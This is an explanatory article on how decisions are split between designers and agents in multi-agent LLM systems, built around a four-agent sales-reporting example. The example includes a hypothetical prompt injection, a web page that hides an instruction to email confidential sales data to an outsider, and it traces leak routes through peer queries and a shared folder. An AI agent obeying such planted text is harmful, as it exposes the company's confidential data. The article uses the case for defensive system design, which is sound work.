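# Design-fixed and runtime-emergent decisions in multi-agent LLM systems, and what the difference means for safety

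## Multi-agent LLM systems and when their decisions are made

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. In a multi-agent LLM system, several LLMs, or several copies of one, work on a task together by sending each other messages. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) lists financial trading, medical consultation and software development among the uses.

People make some of the decisions in a multi-agent LLM system before it runs. They write the agents' instructions, assign their tools and set which agents may message which others. The agents make the rest while they work, including who does which part of the job, who asks whom for help and when the job counts as done. Anyone who builds or vouches for such a system needs to know which decisions are left to the agents, because the design documents show only the ones people made in advance.

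### Agents, tools and the harness

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. On each pass, the model receives its instructions and a memory of earlier steps, then produces either an answer or a tool call, which is structured text that requests an action such as a database query. The model cannot run the query itself, so ordinary software called the harness reads the tool call, runs the query and adds the result to the model's input for the next pass. In a multi-agent system, the harness also carries messages between agents and enforces limits, such as on spending.

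People use the word "harness" loosely. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, found it applied to whole coding products and to the scaffolds that run benchmark tests. His own definition requires four things while the agent is working: a loop, an interface to tools, management of what enters the model's context, and a means of control that does not depend on "the mere obedience of the model". Code that rejects outside email addresses meets the last condition, but an instruction never to email outsiders does not.

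*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) further divides this kind of control into sandboxes and permissions. A sandbox sets the boundary that the software can enforce, and permissions determine which actions inside that boundary the agent may take without asking. Either can fail while the other works. The harness can also contain decisions that an observer might attribute to the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes among the harness's functions determining what the model sees, how it recovers from failures and when it may stop.

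### A reporting system with four agents

Picture a company whose managers want a short weekly report on how their sales compare with the market. Four agents produce it.

The planner is an orchestrator: it receives the request, splits it up, assigns the parts and combines the results. The database reader can query the company's sales records, some of which are confidential. The web searcher can open public web pages, which contain text written by strangers. The mailer can send email inside or outside the company. Normally, the planner gets figures from the database reader and a competitor's published numbers from the web searcher, writes the report and passes it to the mailer. But a web page could contain a hidden instruction to send the sales table to an outside address. How far that instruction spreads depends on which agents can message which others, and on who decides what to do with a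 message once it arrives.

Each agent's role is the job its designers give it, through its instructions, its tools or both. Limiting an agent's tools restricts it more strictly than instructions do. If only the mailer holds the email tool, no other agent can send mail directly, whatever its instructions, but if all four agents held every tool and differed only in their instructions, any of them could. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tests systems at several points between these two designs. In its browser tests, one version gave each specialist a single ability (navigating, filling in forms, scrolling or clicking). In its coding tests, several specialists kept the tool for running Python, and only one could write code.

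### Star, chain and mesh

The topology of a system is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. It is easiest to draw as a directed graph, in which each agent is a point and an arrow from one agent to another means that the first can message the second. With P for the planner, D for the database reader, W for the web searcher and M for the mailer, three common patterns look like this (in the mesh, every line runs both ways):

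```
Star      D <--> P <--> W
                 ^
                 |
                 v
                 M

Chain     P --> D --> W --> M

Mesh      P <--> D
          ^ \  / ^
          |  \/  |
          |  /\  |
          v /  \ v
          W <--> M
```

In the star, every message passes through the planner. In the chain, each agent passes its output to the next and receives nothing back. In the mesh, every agent can message every other, so the web searcher can write to the mailer without the planner receiving the message.

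The names for network layouts are not standard. Hagag and colleagues use "mesh" for agents that communicate as peers with no central coordinator. *Corrupting Ties* (2026), an experiment with networks of five agents, uses the term only for a network in which each agent receives messages from three of the other four. It calls a network "fully connected" if each agent receives messages from all four. Before applying a result about mesh systems, it helps to check which agents can communicate with each other.

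A topology also doesn't show who has final authority. Two systems can have identical arrows even if the planner can overrule every other agent in one and the agents vote in the other. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) makes this distinction by listing authority separately from message flow. An arrow shows only that a message is possible. Li and colleagues stress that whether any agent sends one in a given run, and whether the result depends on it, is a separate matter.

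### Template, realized graph and trace

Because a system's possible and actual structures differ, one term for "the architecture" is not enough. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari et al., 2026), a survey of 77 works on LLM workflows, provides three terms.

The template is the reusable specification that exists before anyone has seen a particular input. They write it

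Ḡ = (V, E, Φ, Σ, A)

where the bar over the G marks it as the reusable version, and the five parts are:

- V, the set of nodes. In a multi-agent system these include the agents; a node can also be a single step such as a validation check.
- E, the set of directed edges, meaning the arrows along which control, data or messages flow.
- Φ (phi), the settings of each node: its prompt, its tools, the model it runs on.
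- Σ (sigma), the policy for scheduling and routing, which determines what runs next.
- A, the set of changes the system may make to its own structure, such as switching a node on or adding one.

The realized graph, written Gʳᵘⁿ, is the structure that one run uses, given an input x and whatever happens during the run. If this week's request concerns only internal sales and the planner never calls the web searcher, the realized graph has three agents although the template has four. Every run has a realized graph, even in a completely rigid system, where it may equal the template.

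The execution trace records what happened:

τ = {(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ, cₜ)}, for t = 1, …, T

Here τ (tau) is the trace, t numbers the steps and T is the last step. At each step, sₜ is the state of the system or its surroundings, aₜ is the action taken, oₜ is the resulting observation and cₜ is the cost in tokens, time or money. If the database reader's query times out and it sends the query again, the trace shows the retry, but the realized graph looks the same as in a run without the timeout.

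What counts as "used" is partly a convention. When ranking which channels to protect, Li and colleagues include an edge only if some agent reads its message before the system produces its outcome. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, prefers to store the trace as a graph of events, with links showing which event depended on which. When agents work in parallel and create further agents, a numbered list does not show those dependencies by itself.

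### When structure is settled, and how much of it can change

Yue and colleagues sort systems by when their structure is settled. Offline structure is settled before deployment, when an engineer or a search program chooses the agents and their links, which the system then keeps. Pre-execution structure is settled after a request arrives but before work begins, for example when the system reads the request and chooses a team for it. In-execution structure is settled during the work, for example when a planner brings in another agent halfway through.

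They then distinguish four degrees to which the structure can vary at that point. The last column lists example methods from their survey.

| Degree | What can vary in a run | In the reporting system | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing beyond what the template already contains | The same four agents and links serve every request | AFlow searches for a good workflow before deployment, then keeps it |
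| Select | Which parts of a larger, fixed graph are active | The web searcher stays off when the request concerns internal figures only | Adaptive Graph Pruning cuts agents and links from a complete graph |
| Generate | The whole graph, built afresh before the run | A generator writes a new team and its links for this request | Assemble Your Crew samples roles and links for each query |
| Edit | The graph, while the run is under way | Two sources disagree, so the planner adds a fact-checking agent | MetaGen revises roles and links after contradictions and failures |

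A system with a rule such as "if retrieval fails, retry once" is still static in this scheme, because somebody wrote the branch into the template. A system is dynamic if a model draws up a new workflow for each request, even if engineers trained that model offline, because the structure of a given run does not exist until the request arrives. Selecting parts of a larger graph also counts as dynamic, though it is the mildest form, because it can never produce a checker, tool or link that the larger graph lacked. This limits flexibility but lets a safety reviewer inspect every part that could appear.

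The scheme covers only structure. A planner can rewrite its question to the database reader five times, asking for more sensitive records each time, without changing the structure. Someone judging safety also needs to classify the planner's choice of what to ask.

### Fixed, bounded and open decisions

The useful unit for that purpose is the single decision, and the difference between fixed and runtime decisions is one of degree. People settle a fixed decision before the run, and the agents cannot change it. The agents make a bounded decision at runtime, but they choose from options that people set beforehand. The agents also make an open decision at runtime, but nobody listed the options.

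In the reporting system, the rule that only the mailer holds the email tool is fixed. The planner's choice of which of three colleagues to contact next is bounded. The content of its message is open, as is the job description of any new agent the harness lets it create. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) describes similar steps for routing. Designers can list the permitted transitions in a graph before the run, and a routing rule can then pick one of them based on what has happened so far. The designers decide separately whether the set of agents that may receive a task can itself change.

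A single feature of a system can mix the categories. Zhang counts five kinds of runtime decision, from when to create a sub-agent to when to stop, and cites Kimi K2.5 as an example. Moonshot trained its orchestrator to create up to 100 sub-agents, and how many it creates depends on what it learned in training. If the harness enforces the limit, the number is bounded, but any instructions the orchestrator writes for those sub-agents remain open-ended. Calling such a system "dynamic" hides this difference, which determines what a tester can enumerate, what a limit can block and what a log has to capture.

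A bounded decision can still be unsafe, because the list of options somebody approved may include a bad one, such as "email the sales table to any address," and the agent may pick it.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

People often call runtime decisions "emergent", which causes confusion because the word is also used for group effects. A group effect is a pattern that results from many agents' choices although no single agent chose it. When the planner decides on its own to ask the web searcher for a second opinion, that is a single agent's choice, and a log can show which agent made it and when.

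De Wolf and Holvoet (2005), in *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation*, made a related distinction for engineers of older multi-agent systems. They used "emergence" only for coherent system-level patterns, such as a traffic jam, that arise from interactions between the parts. They called a system self-organising if it acquires and maintains its own structure without outside control, and argued that either can occur without the other. Later authors have not all followed this usage. For example, Moore (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, uses "emergent roles" for roles that agents take on through learning or negotiation, which is closer to self-organisation.

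*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) provides the clearest demonstration of a group effect among LLM agents. In its experiments, populations of 24 copies of a model played a naming game. At each step the software picked two agents at random, and each named a letter from a list of ten. Both agents' scores rose if the letters matched and fell if they didn't. Agents remembered only their own last five encounters, the prompt did not mention a population, and nothing rewarded agreement across the group. The populations still converged on a single letter, by the fifteenth round for three of the four models.

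The agents also settled on some letters more often than others, even with the two models whose agents showed no significant preference on their first move. A non-significant test is weak evidence that no preference existed. But in a version with two letters, the researchers could track the skew as it developed, and it appeared by each agent's third interaction. The game is very simple and the models are now old, so the result shows that such effects can happen but is little evidence of how often they do in working systems.

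Every choice in the game was bounded, since the agents picked from a short list and had no say in whom they met. A designer therefore cannot rule out group effects by closing off open decisions, and checking agents one at a time can miss them. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests for structure at the level of the group, and finds signs of it in a guessing game whose players could not message each other directly.

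### Older multi-agent engineering

The question of what to settle at design time predates LLMs. Moore describes the contract net protocol of 1980, in which a manager agent announces a task, other agents bid for it, and the manager gives it to the best bidder. Designers fix this procedure in advance, but the bidding determines the winner at runtime, so allocation is bounded.

In the late 1990s, *A Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design*, by Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny, treated a system as an organisation of interacting roles that the designer analyses and specifies. *An Adaptive Agent Oriented Software Architecture*, from the same period, recommended defining each agent's responsibilities and initial communication links at design time. It allowed the links to change later and gave designers ways to limit those changes.

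The MOISE model went further and let agents swap roles, take on new obligations and add roles at runtime. According to *MOS-2* (2015), a review of such models, the logic for reorganising was fixed at design time. *Active Exploitation of Redundancies in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Systems* (2021) reports that MOISE's successor, MOISE+, kept predefined patterns for planned reorganisations and left unplanned ones to the agents. The usual argument for flexibility was that a team with rigid roles copes badly when a player fails or the situation changes. It came from robot football, where players swap attacking and defending roles during a match.

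This debate also applies to LLM agents, with one complication. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov note that classical methods for specifying coordination usually assume predictable processes and messages of a known form. An LLM agent's output is sampled from a probability distribution, its messages are ordinary prose, and their meaning can drift from one exchange to the next without an obvious error at any step. A designer can still fix the roles and links, as engineers did in the 1990s, but the prose sent along those links isn't fixed in advance unless the harness forces it into a set format.

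## Listing which decisions are fixed and which are made at runtime

To find out which decisions in a system are fixed, someone has to list them in a table and record five things about each: who makes the decision, when, from what options, what enforces the choice, and where the system records it. Checking enforcement tends to change the list of fixed decisions most, because people describe the system they meant to build rather than the one they built.

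The rule that only the mailer sends email is fixed if the harness withholds the email tool from the other agents. If the rule exists only in their prompts, its row should record that each agent decides during the run whether to send email and that nothing enforces the rule, though the designers may consider the matter settled. It helps to sort rows by what enforces each rule, regardless of who wrote it.

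Configuration files and code are better sources for the rows than documentation. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026) studied 70 agent projects, mostly by reading their source code. Several seemed to let sub-agents create further sub-agents to any depth, but their code contained a depth limit. A description can just as easily promise a limit that the code lacks. The study also found that 40% of the projects kept no trail of security events and another 35% kept only plain logs. This suggests that records will often be limited or missing, and "nowhere" is a valid and useful answer to the question about records.

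For a first list of rows, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov give seven things that a specification of coordination should state:

- the agents, with the form of their inputs and outputs
- the permitted messages
- who has authority over which decision
- whether agents act in turn, in rounds or independently
- how the system combines their outputs
- when it stops
- what it does when an agent times out, returns something malformed or keeps disagreeing

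According to the paper, builders usually leave the handling of failures implicit. Its seven-item list is incomplete for safety purposes because the paper deliberately puts tools and data in a separate layer. An inventory built from the list alone would omit both the email tool and the sales database, so tools, permissions and shared storage need rows of their own.

### What designers usually settle

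The set of agents is the easiest row unless an agent can create another one. *Orchestral AI* (2026) describes a framework in which a sub-agent is a tool and can call further sub-agents. The row then needs to state how many agents each agent may create and how many levels deep this may go. If every agent may create three others and the limit is two levels, one planner can end up with 3 + 9 = 12 agents below it, but without a depth limit the number is unbounded and reviewers can't list every possible agent.

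Designers usually choose the model behind each agent too, but some systems leave this choice to the orchestrator. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a team of agents that turns mathematics into computer-checkable proofs. The orchestrator picks each sub-agent's role, starting instructions, files and model tier when it hands out a task. A reviewer who assumed that role and model are fixed by design would misclassify both decisions in this system.

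Roles need the most scrutiny, because an agent can depart from a role that is written only in its prompt. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that enforces a role by limiting tools. Its code explorer receives only tools that read files, so it cannot modify one by accident, however it interprets its job. The designers also withheld the to-do list from sub-agents, because conflicts arose when a sub-agent and the main agent both tried to update it. In the proof-writing team, parallel sub-agents each receive a separate set of files to edit, but *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* calls this "a working convention rather than an enforced restriction". A convention may be adequate for cooperative agents writing proofs, but the choice of which file to edit still belongs in the inventory as a runtime decision.

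Even an enforced role can allow more than its name suggests. The terminal agent's "web tools" sub-agent can fetch web pages and write files, a combination a reviewer would want to know about if some of those pages came from untrusted sources. The inventory should therefore list each sub-agent's tools, with the role name only as a label.

Links between agents need more than one diagram, because an agent can receive a copy of every message and still have no power to assign work. Krishnamaneni and Kurni separate the control graph, which names the permitted delegations and handoffs, from the message graph, which specifies who receives each output. Both graphs describe permissions, so a permitted link belongs in the inventory even if no agent has used it in fifty runs. Deleting it would hide a route that an agent might take in the next run. It is also a mistake to treat every permitted link as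 part of how the system normally works, and to put testing effort into routes that agents hardly ever choose.

Shared storage creates links that the diagram omits. Suppose the reporting system uses the star, except that the web searcher and the database reader can also message each other. That gives eight of the twelve possible arrows among four agents. If the designers then add a project folder that all four can read and write, it creates the other four links, including one from the web searcher to the mailer, which the designers had left out on purpose. When the web searcher saves its notes in the folder and the mailer opens them, no message is sent that the harness could reject.

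A folder can also carry text from one run to a later one, which a diagram of a single run would not show. Such stores are common. Among Wei's 70 projects, 16 kept their context mainly in files and 19 combined several methods, while only three relied mainly on the model's context window. Not all of these stores are open to more than one agent, so the row has to name which agents read and write to the store. Krishnamaneni and Kurni use the term "state contract" for the rules on who may modify an artifact, how the system merges updates, and where a run can resume.

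### How a delegation and a peer query work

Agents hand over tasks in the same way that they query databases, by producing a tool call. The planner in the reporting system might produce this one:

```
delegate(
  to      = "database reader",
  task    = "Total sales by region for last week",
  context = "For the weekly report. Round to thousands.",
  steps   = 20
)
```

What follows takes five steps.

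1. The harness checks the call. It can reject an unknown recipient, or a request for more steps than the planner may give away.
2. The harness starts the database reader, or wakes it, and builds its input from the task, the context and its standing instructions.
3. The database reader runs its own loop, with its own tools, until it finishes or runs out of steps.
4. The harness takes the final answer and adds it to the planner's input as the result of the tool call.
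5. The planner decides what to do with the answer. In some systems it carries on with other work in the meantime and calls a separate tool when it needs to wait.

Systems differ in how much context they pass in the second step. In the proof-writing team, a sub-agent cannot see the orchestrator's conversation and works only from what it is given. The prompt template in *AOrchestra* (2026) includes the user's original question as well as the task, the available tools and the number of steps left. Including the question helps a sub-agent interpret a vague task, but it also shows every sub-agent what the user wanted overall.

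In *SemaClaw* (2026), the orchestrator receives a sub-agent's result without the reasoning that led to it, which keeps the orchestrator's context short on long tasks. But if a web page misleads a sub-agent that is searching the web, the orchestrator receives a tidy summary without the steps where the error occurred.

Authority passes separately from context. An orchestrator that assigns tools to a new sub-agent passes on authority explicitly, and the inventory should record whether it can assign tools it doesn't hold itself. Standing specialists such as the database reader give the planner indirect access without transferring any permission. The planner cannot open the sales database itself, but in practice it can get whatever data the database reader will return.

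A peer query uses a similar call but has a different outcome. Suppose the web searcher, to narrow its search, asks the database reader which product lines the company sells in Spain. The harness checks that the link exists and adds the question to the database reader's input. The database reader looks up the answer with its own permissions and replies, and the web searcher continues its existing task. Neither agent has delegated a task, but the web searcher, which reads web pages written by strangers, now holds company data because an agent with more access answered a reasonable question.

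A handoff differs from both because it transfers control of the active run. The receiving agent then decides what happens next, which may include when to stop.

In many systems the harness cannot distinguish these cases because the message content is ordinary prose. For example, "Could you check the Spanish totals and add them to the report?" begins as a query and ends as a delegation. Typed messages, which carry a sender, a task identifier and a payload in separate fields, make attribution easier but don't restrict what the payload can contain.

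### The five runtime decisions

The rows in the second half of the inventory are Zhang's five kinds of runtime decision. The scheme is based on one researcher's reading of 84 selected works up to May 2026, many of them about training. It is useful for remembering decisions to list, but Zhang never meant it as a complete list of what agents decide. For instance, it omits the choice of which query the database reader runs.

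**When to spawn an agent.** An orchestrator can create a sub-agent or carry on alone at any point. Builders often steer this choice with advice. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces a harness prompt that tells the main agent to delegate side tasks that can run in parallel, and to do urgent work itself if its next step depends on the result. The agent can ignore this advice. The harness can cap the number of agents, but it can't easily enforce good judgement about whether a subtask is worth delegating.

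The effect of spawning a sub-agent is also hard to judge afterwards. Zhang points out that the record of a run in which an orchestrator creates a sub-agent doesn't show how the same run would have gone without it. Comparing runs with and without sub-agents doesn't solve this, since the orchestrator may have spawned more of them on harder tasks. A log can therefore show that the planner created a fact-checker, and when, but not whether the fact-checker made any difference.

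**Whom to delegate to** is usually the most tightly bounded of the five decisions, because the harness needs a list of possible recipients. That list can include tools as well as agents. In ParaManager, one of the methods Zhang surveys, the orchestrator chooses from a single set of sub-agents and tools, so its options could include both "ask the database reader" and "run the query myself". If the planner in the reporting system had such a list, the row would have to specify which permissions apply to each option.

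**How to communicate.** Agents decide the content, length and format of their messages, and in some systems also who talks to whom in a given round. Designers can easily fix the format in advance, but not the content. Some designs don't use text. In LatentMAS, also in Zhang's survey, agents exchange continuous internal values instead of words. An auditor would have no text to read, so the inventory should state the medium as well as which agents are connected.

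**How to combine results.** Designers often overlook this row because combining sounds like clerical work. Krishnamaneni and Kurni show with a small calculation that the method of combining can decide the answer. Nine workers vote yes or no in three groups of three, and each group's leader reports to a supervisor. Suppose the groups cast two, two and zero yes votes. If the leaders report only their group's majority, the supervisor sees two groups out of three in favour and answers yes. If they report the counts, the supervisor sees four yes votes out of nine and answers no. The two methods disagree on 54 of the 512 possible voting patterns. This arithmetic is exact, but it uses a simplified model with binary votes, so it doesn't show how often real teams go wrong this way. In the reporting system, the planner combines prose without a formula and can settle a conflict between two sales figures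 without telling anyone about it.

**When to stop.** In a single run, a sub-agent can declare its task complete, the orchestrator can declare the whole job complete, and the harness can cut either of them off. The *AOrchestra* prompt tells a sub-agent to finish at once when five or fewer steps remain, and one version adds that a sub-agent loses its work if it runs out of steps before finishing. The step limit is enforced, but the sub-agent may not follow the instruction to finish in time.

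*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) lets sub-agents finish, abandon their current path, or ask the main agent for a changed task or a larger budget. If an agent can ask for a larger budget and get it, the budget is no longer fixed, and the inventory needs a separate row for any limit the harness sets on the total. Zhang found no work in the pool that directly trained an orchestrator to decide when to stop. The systems stopped when they received an outside signal or reached a preset number of steps.

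### Training as a third time of decision

Designers make some decisions before the run, and agents make others during it. Before either, the people who train the model make an agent more or less inclined to delegate, double-check or keep going, but they don't settle what it will do in any particular run. The template has no line for recording these inclinations.

Agent Swarm, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the clearest public example. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company's technical report, explains how Moonshot trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Moonshot updated only the orchestrator. The sub-agents were frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and training treated their answers as part of the environment. Moonshot did this because the final answer doesn't show which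 sub-agents did well, so rewarding them all for the outcome would have reinforced some mistakes and discouraged some good work.

The score for an answer y to a task x had three parts:

r(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because otherwise it tended to settle into doing everything alone. An orchestrator can collect that reward by creating sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the middle term rewards subtasks that sub-agents complete. The last term measures the quality of the answer. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, leaving only the last term.

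Moonshot also limited how long a run could take, using a measure called critical steps:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ ( S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t) )

At each stage t, this measure adds the main agent's steps to those of the slowest sub-agent i. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three sub-agents that need 4, 6 and 10 steps, the stage counts as 1 + 10 = 11 steps. If it instead splits the 10-step job evenly between two sub-agents, the count falls to 1 + 6 = 7, although the total work is still 21 steps. The measure is lower when work is split evenly, but it doesn't account for how many agents handle a confidential document.

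The training tasks involved wide searches and long documents that a single agent could hardly finish within its step budget, and the prompts did not explicitly tell the model to work in parallel. The orchestrator learned to split up work without a written rule. Someone listing the system's decisions may therefore read the deployed prompts and not find the reason it creates so many agents.

Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* help page lists a maximum of 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for the current version, which runs on the Kimi K3 model. Those figures date from K2.6 in April 2026; Zhang gives 100 and 1,500 for K2.5. They are the company's own numbers, and the help page is inconsistent about the second, giving "over 4,000" tool calls per task in one place and "up to 4,000" steps in another. The 4,000 figure is therefore not good evidence that the harness enforces a limit.

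Zhang also questions whether coordination learned at one team size holds at another, which researchers have hardly studied. The training that Moonshot disclosed used swarms of up to 100 agents, while the figure of 300 refers to deployment. The underlying model also keeps changing. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported a further trained version of K3 in October.

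Models have measurably different tendencies. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested various models as orchestrators and counted how many sub-agents each kept running at once. Kimi K2.5 had the highest average but gained no more speed from this than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer, so a tendency to parallelise does not imply skill at it. The comparison shows that changing the model can change how many agents a run creates, even when every row about links, tools and roles stays the same. It cannot show that Moonshot's particular training of Kimi caused the difference, because the models differ in many other ways. The row for the model should therefore give the exact version, with any known tendency noted beside it as a tendency and not listed in the enforcement column.

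### A pipeline, a supervisor and a coding product

The same questions produce quite different lists for different kinds of system. In a fixed pipeline, the developer sets the stages and their order, and each stage works on the previous one's output. MetaGPT has a similar design, and Wei describes its agents as coordinating through the artifacts they generate. In this kind of system, spawning, delegation and the order of work are all fixed. Each agent's output is still decided at runtime, which leaves a lot open because the next stage builds on it.

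Pure pipelines are rare among current harnesses. Wei classed one of the 70 projects as a pure pipeline, 13 as having an orchestrator and workers, and nine as having several levels of sub-agents. However, the count covers harnesses and frameworks, and a developer can build a pipeline on top of many of them.

In a supervisor system, one agent assigns work to other agents and combines their responses. Krishnamaneni and Kurni checked the documentation of four Python frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and the OpenAI Agents SDK) on 16 November 2026 and found a supervisor pattern in all of them. Microsoft had by then archived AutoGen and was directing new projects to its Agent Framework. For an inventory, the most important choice is whether code or a model does the routing, and the shared label doesn't show this. The OpenAI Agents SDK allows either. If code does the routing, the developer has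 already written the rule for who acts next, whereas a model makes that decision anew in every run. Krishnamaneni and Kurni did not test how any of the frameworks behaves.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, the vendor also makes some of the decisions. According to Zhang's account of the documentation as of May 2026, Anthropic supplies built-in sub-agents for exploring code, planning and general work, and users can define their own. A lead agent assigns subtasks and combines the results. At least three parties therefore make decisions: the vendor, the user who configures the product, and the lead agent. A company that adopts the product has direct control only over how its users configure it.

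| Decision | Fixed pipeline | Supervisor built on a framework | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which kinds of agent exist | Developer | Developer | Anthropic, plus the user's own definitions |
| Who works next | Developer, through the order of stages | A model or the developer's code | Lead agent |
| How results combine | Each stage builds on the last | Supervisor | Lead agent |
| What the messages contain | The agents | The agents | The agents |

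Every cell in the bottom row is the same. According to Zhang, Anthropic has warned that sub-agents make it harder for users to understand and steer a running workflow.

### The reporting system's inventory

The table below completes the inventory for one version of the reporting system. This version uses the star with the extra link between the web searcher and the database reader, and the shared folder. The planner may create up to two temporary fact-checkers, which can only read web pages and message the planner. The harness stops any run after 60 steps.

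The rows to read first are those where nothing enforces the answer. The web searcher may ask the database reader for anything, and the database reader may query any sales table. The web searcher may save what it learns to the shared folder, where the mailer can read it, and the mailer may write to any address. Each of these permissions looks tolerable by itself, but together they let sales records reach a stranger's inbox without going through the planner. Because folder changes aren't recorded, such a leak would also be hard to reconstruct afterwards.

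| Decision | Who decides, and when | Options | What enforces it | Where recorded | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents start the run | Designers, before | The four named agents | Harness | Configuration | Fixed |
| Which model each agent uses | Designers, before | One exact version each | Harness | Configuration | Fixed |
| Who holds the email tool | Designers, before | Mailer only | Harness | Configuration | Fixed |
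| Who may message whom | Designers, before | Star, plus web searcher and database reader; checkers reach only the planner | Harness rejects other recipients | Configuration | Fixed |
| Who can use the shared folder | Designers, before | The four named agents, reading and writing | Folder permissions | Configuration | Fixed |
| What happens if a query fails | Designers, before | Retry once, then tell the planner | Harness | Configuration | Fixed |
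| Which web pages to open | Web searcher, during | Any public page; the prompt asks for competitors' figures only | Nothing | Tool log | Open |
| Whether to create a fact-checker | Planner, during | None, one or two | Harness counts them | Event log | Bounded |
| What the fact-checker's instructions say | Planner, during | Any text | Nothing | Message log | Open |
| Whom to give a subtask | Planner, during | The three colleagues and any fact-checker | Harness | Message log | Bounded |
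| What to ask the database reader | Planner or web searcher, during | Any text | Nothing | Message log | Open |
| Which query to run | Database reader, during | Any query that reads the sales tables | Database blocks changes and other tables | Query log | Open |
| What to save in the folder | Any of the four, during | Any text or file | Nothing | Nowhere | Open |
| How to settle conflicting figures | Planner, during | Any method | Nothing | Nowhere; only the report survives | Open |
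| Whom to email | Mailer, during | Any address | Nothing | Mail log | Open |
| When to stop | Planner, during | Stop or continue, up to 60 steps | Harness enforces only the maximum | Event log | Bounded |

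## Choosing what to fix and what to leave to the agents

Fixing a decision leaves fewer possibilities to check, but it also takes away the agents' ability to respond to something nobody foresaw. For example, the four agents in the reporting system have twelve possible arrows between them. A tester has one pattern of arrows to examine if the topology is fixed, and three if the planner chooses from three prepared topologies. If the system may use any set of arrows, there are 2¹² = 4,096 patterns, and a fifth agent raises that to 2²⁰, more than a million. Many of these patterns would behave alike, and a tester could sample them, but most would still be untried when the system went live.

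Losing adaptability can also be a safety problem. Suppose a competitor restates last year's sales, so that two public sources disagree. A planner that can bring in a fact-checker may find the right number, while one limited to the three other agents has to pick one figure or leave a gap, and the managers may never learn of the conflict. Rigid designs are usually easier to vouch for, but they aren't always the more cautious choice.

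The trade-off applies separately to each row of the inventory. Giving the email tool only to the mailer barely reduces flexibility, because no ordinary report needs a second mailer. But fixing the wording of every message would leave the language models with nothing to do.

### When a static template is enough

Yue and colleagues treat the choice of a workflow as a balance between quality and cost. In simplified form, the designer wants the system with the highest average value of

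R(τ; x) − λ · C(τ)

Here R is the quality of the run τ on request x, C is the run's total cost, and λ is how much quality the designer would give up to save one unit of cost. In an invented example, a fixed pipeline scores 0.80 and costs $1 a run, while a system that can restructure itself scores 0.86 and costs $3. After subtracting λC, the flexible system is ahead by 0.80 to 0.78 at λ = 0.02, but the pipeline is ahead by 0.75 to 0.71 at λ = 0.05.

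The formula has no term for harm. A run that produced an excellent report but leaked the sales table would score higher than one that produced a good report and leaked nothing. Anyone who uses the formula to choose a design has to add a penalty for harm, or exclude the dangerous designs before comparing the rest.

According to the survey, static designs are easier to inspect, constrain and benchmark, but they become brittle when the inputs shift, a tool changes or the work branches unexpectedly. They do best when the range of candidate designs is narrow and the tests can reliably tell a good design from a bad one before deployment. The weekly sales report is a fair candidate for a static design because the request hardly changes from week to week. Reliable testing is harder, because a report with one wrong figure reads just as well as a correct one.

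A static template also lets designers check the structure itself. MermaidFlow, one of the surveyed methods, writes each candidate workflow in a constrained, readable format and checks its validity during the search. VFlow searches for workflows that write hardware code and tests whether the code has valid syntax, works correctly and can be made into a circuit, though few office tasks have tests this good.

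Improving the prompts without changing the structure is easy and often works. However, Yue and colleagues warn that better prompts can make a poor structure look competitive while raising its cost and lowering its robustness. For example, prompting the web searcher to be careful with figures doesn't add a second agent to check them.

### Selecting, generating and editing

Selecting among prepared structures makes sense when requests fall into a few kinds that the system can recognise at the start. Reviewers can inspect every part in advance, and selection sometimes lowers the risk of a run. If a request concerns only internal sales, the system can choose a version without the web searcher, which removes the route by which a stranger's text could reach the other agents. However, selection adds a decision that can go wrong, since the selector may misclassify the request.

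Generating a new structure for each request is harder to justify. It is worthwhile when requests vary so widely that no reasonable set of prepared structures covers them. It also needs an automatic check that can reject a bad structure before it runs, because otherwise each new structure is first tested on a customer's actual request.

A system has to edit its structure during a run only when the information that should determine that structure appears after work has begun and no existing branch covers it. Designers can anticipate many of these cases. For example, they can foresee that two sources may disagree and write "if the figures conflict, call the fact-checker" into the template.

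Yue and colleagues note that flexible methods enlarge the set of possible actions, make it harder to tell which choice caused a good or bad result, and increase the need for explicit budget limits. Research prototypes often lack those limits. The survey's comparison of dynamic methods includes ten that work purely by editing during execution, and it records no cost handling for seven of them and a hard budget only for AgentConductor.

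A sensible default is to start with a static template, add branches for problems the designer can anticipate, and move to selection when the requests clearly differ in kind. Generation and editing should come last, and only when there is evidence that the simpler versions fail.

### An experiment on who chooses the roles

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) is the largest published experiment to challenge this default. It compares ways of dividing work among agents and argues against assigning roles in advance. The experiment covers eight models, teams of 4 to 256 agents and eight protocols, four of which are inspired by biology and left for a later paper. The text gives the total as more than 25,000 runs, but the runs listed in the table of experiments add up to 20,810.

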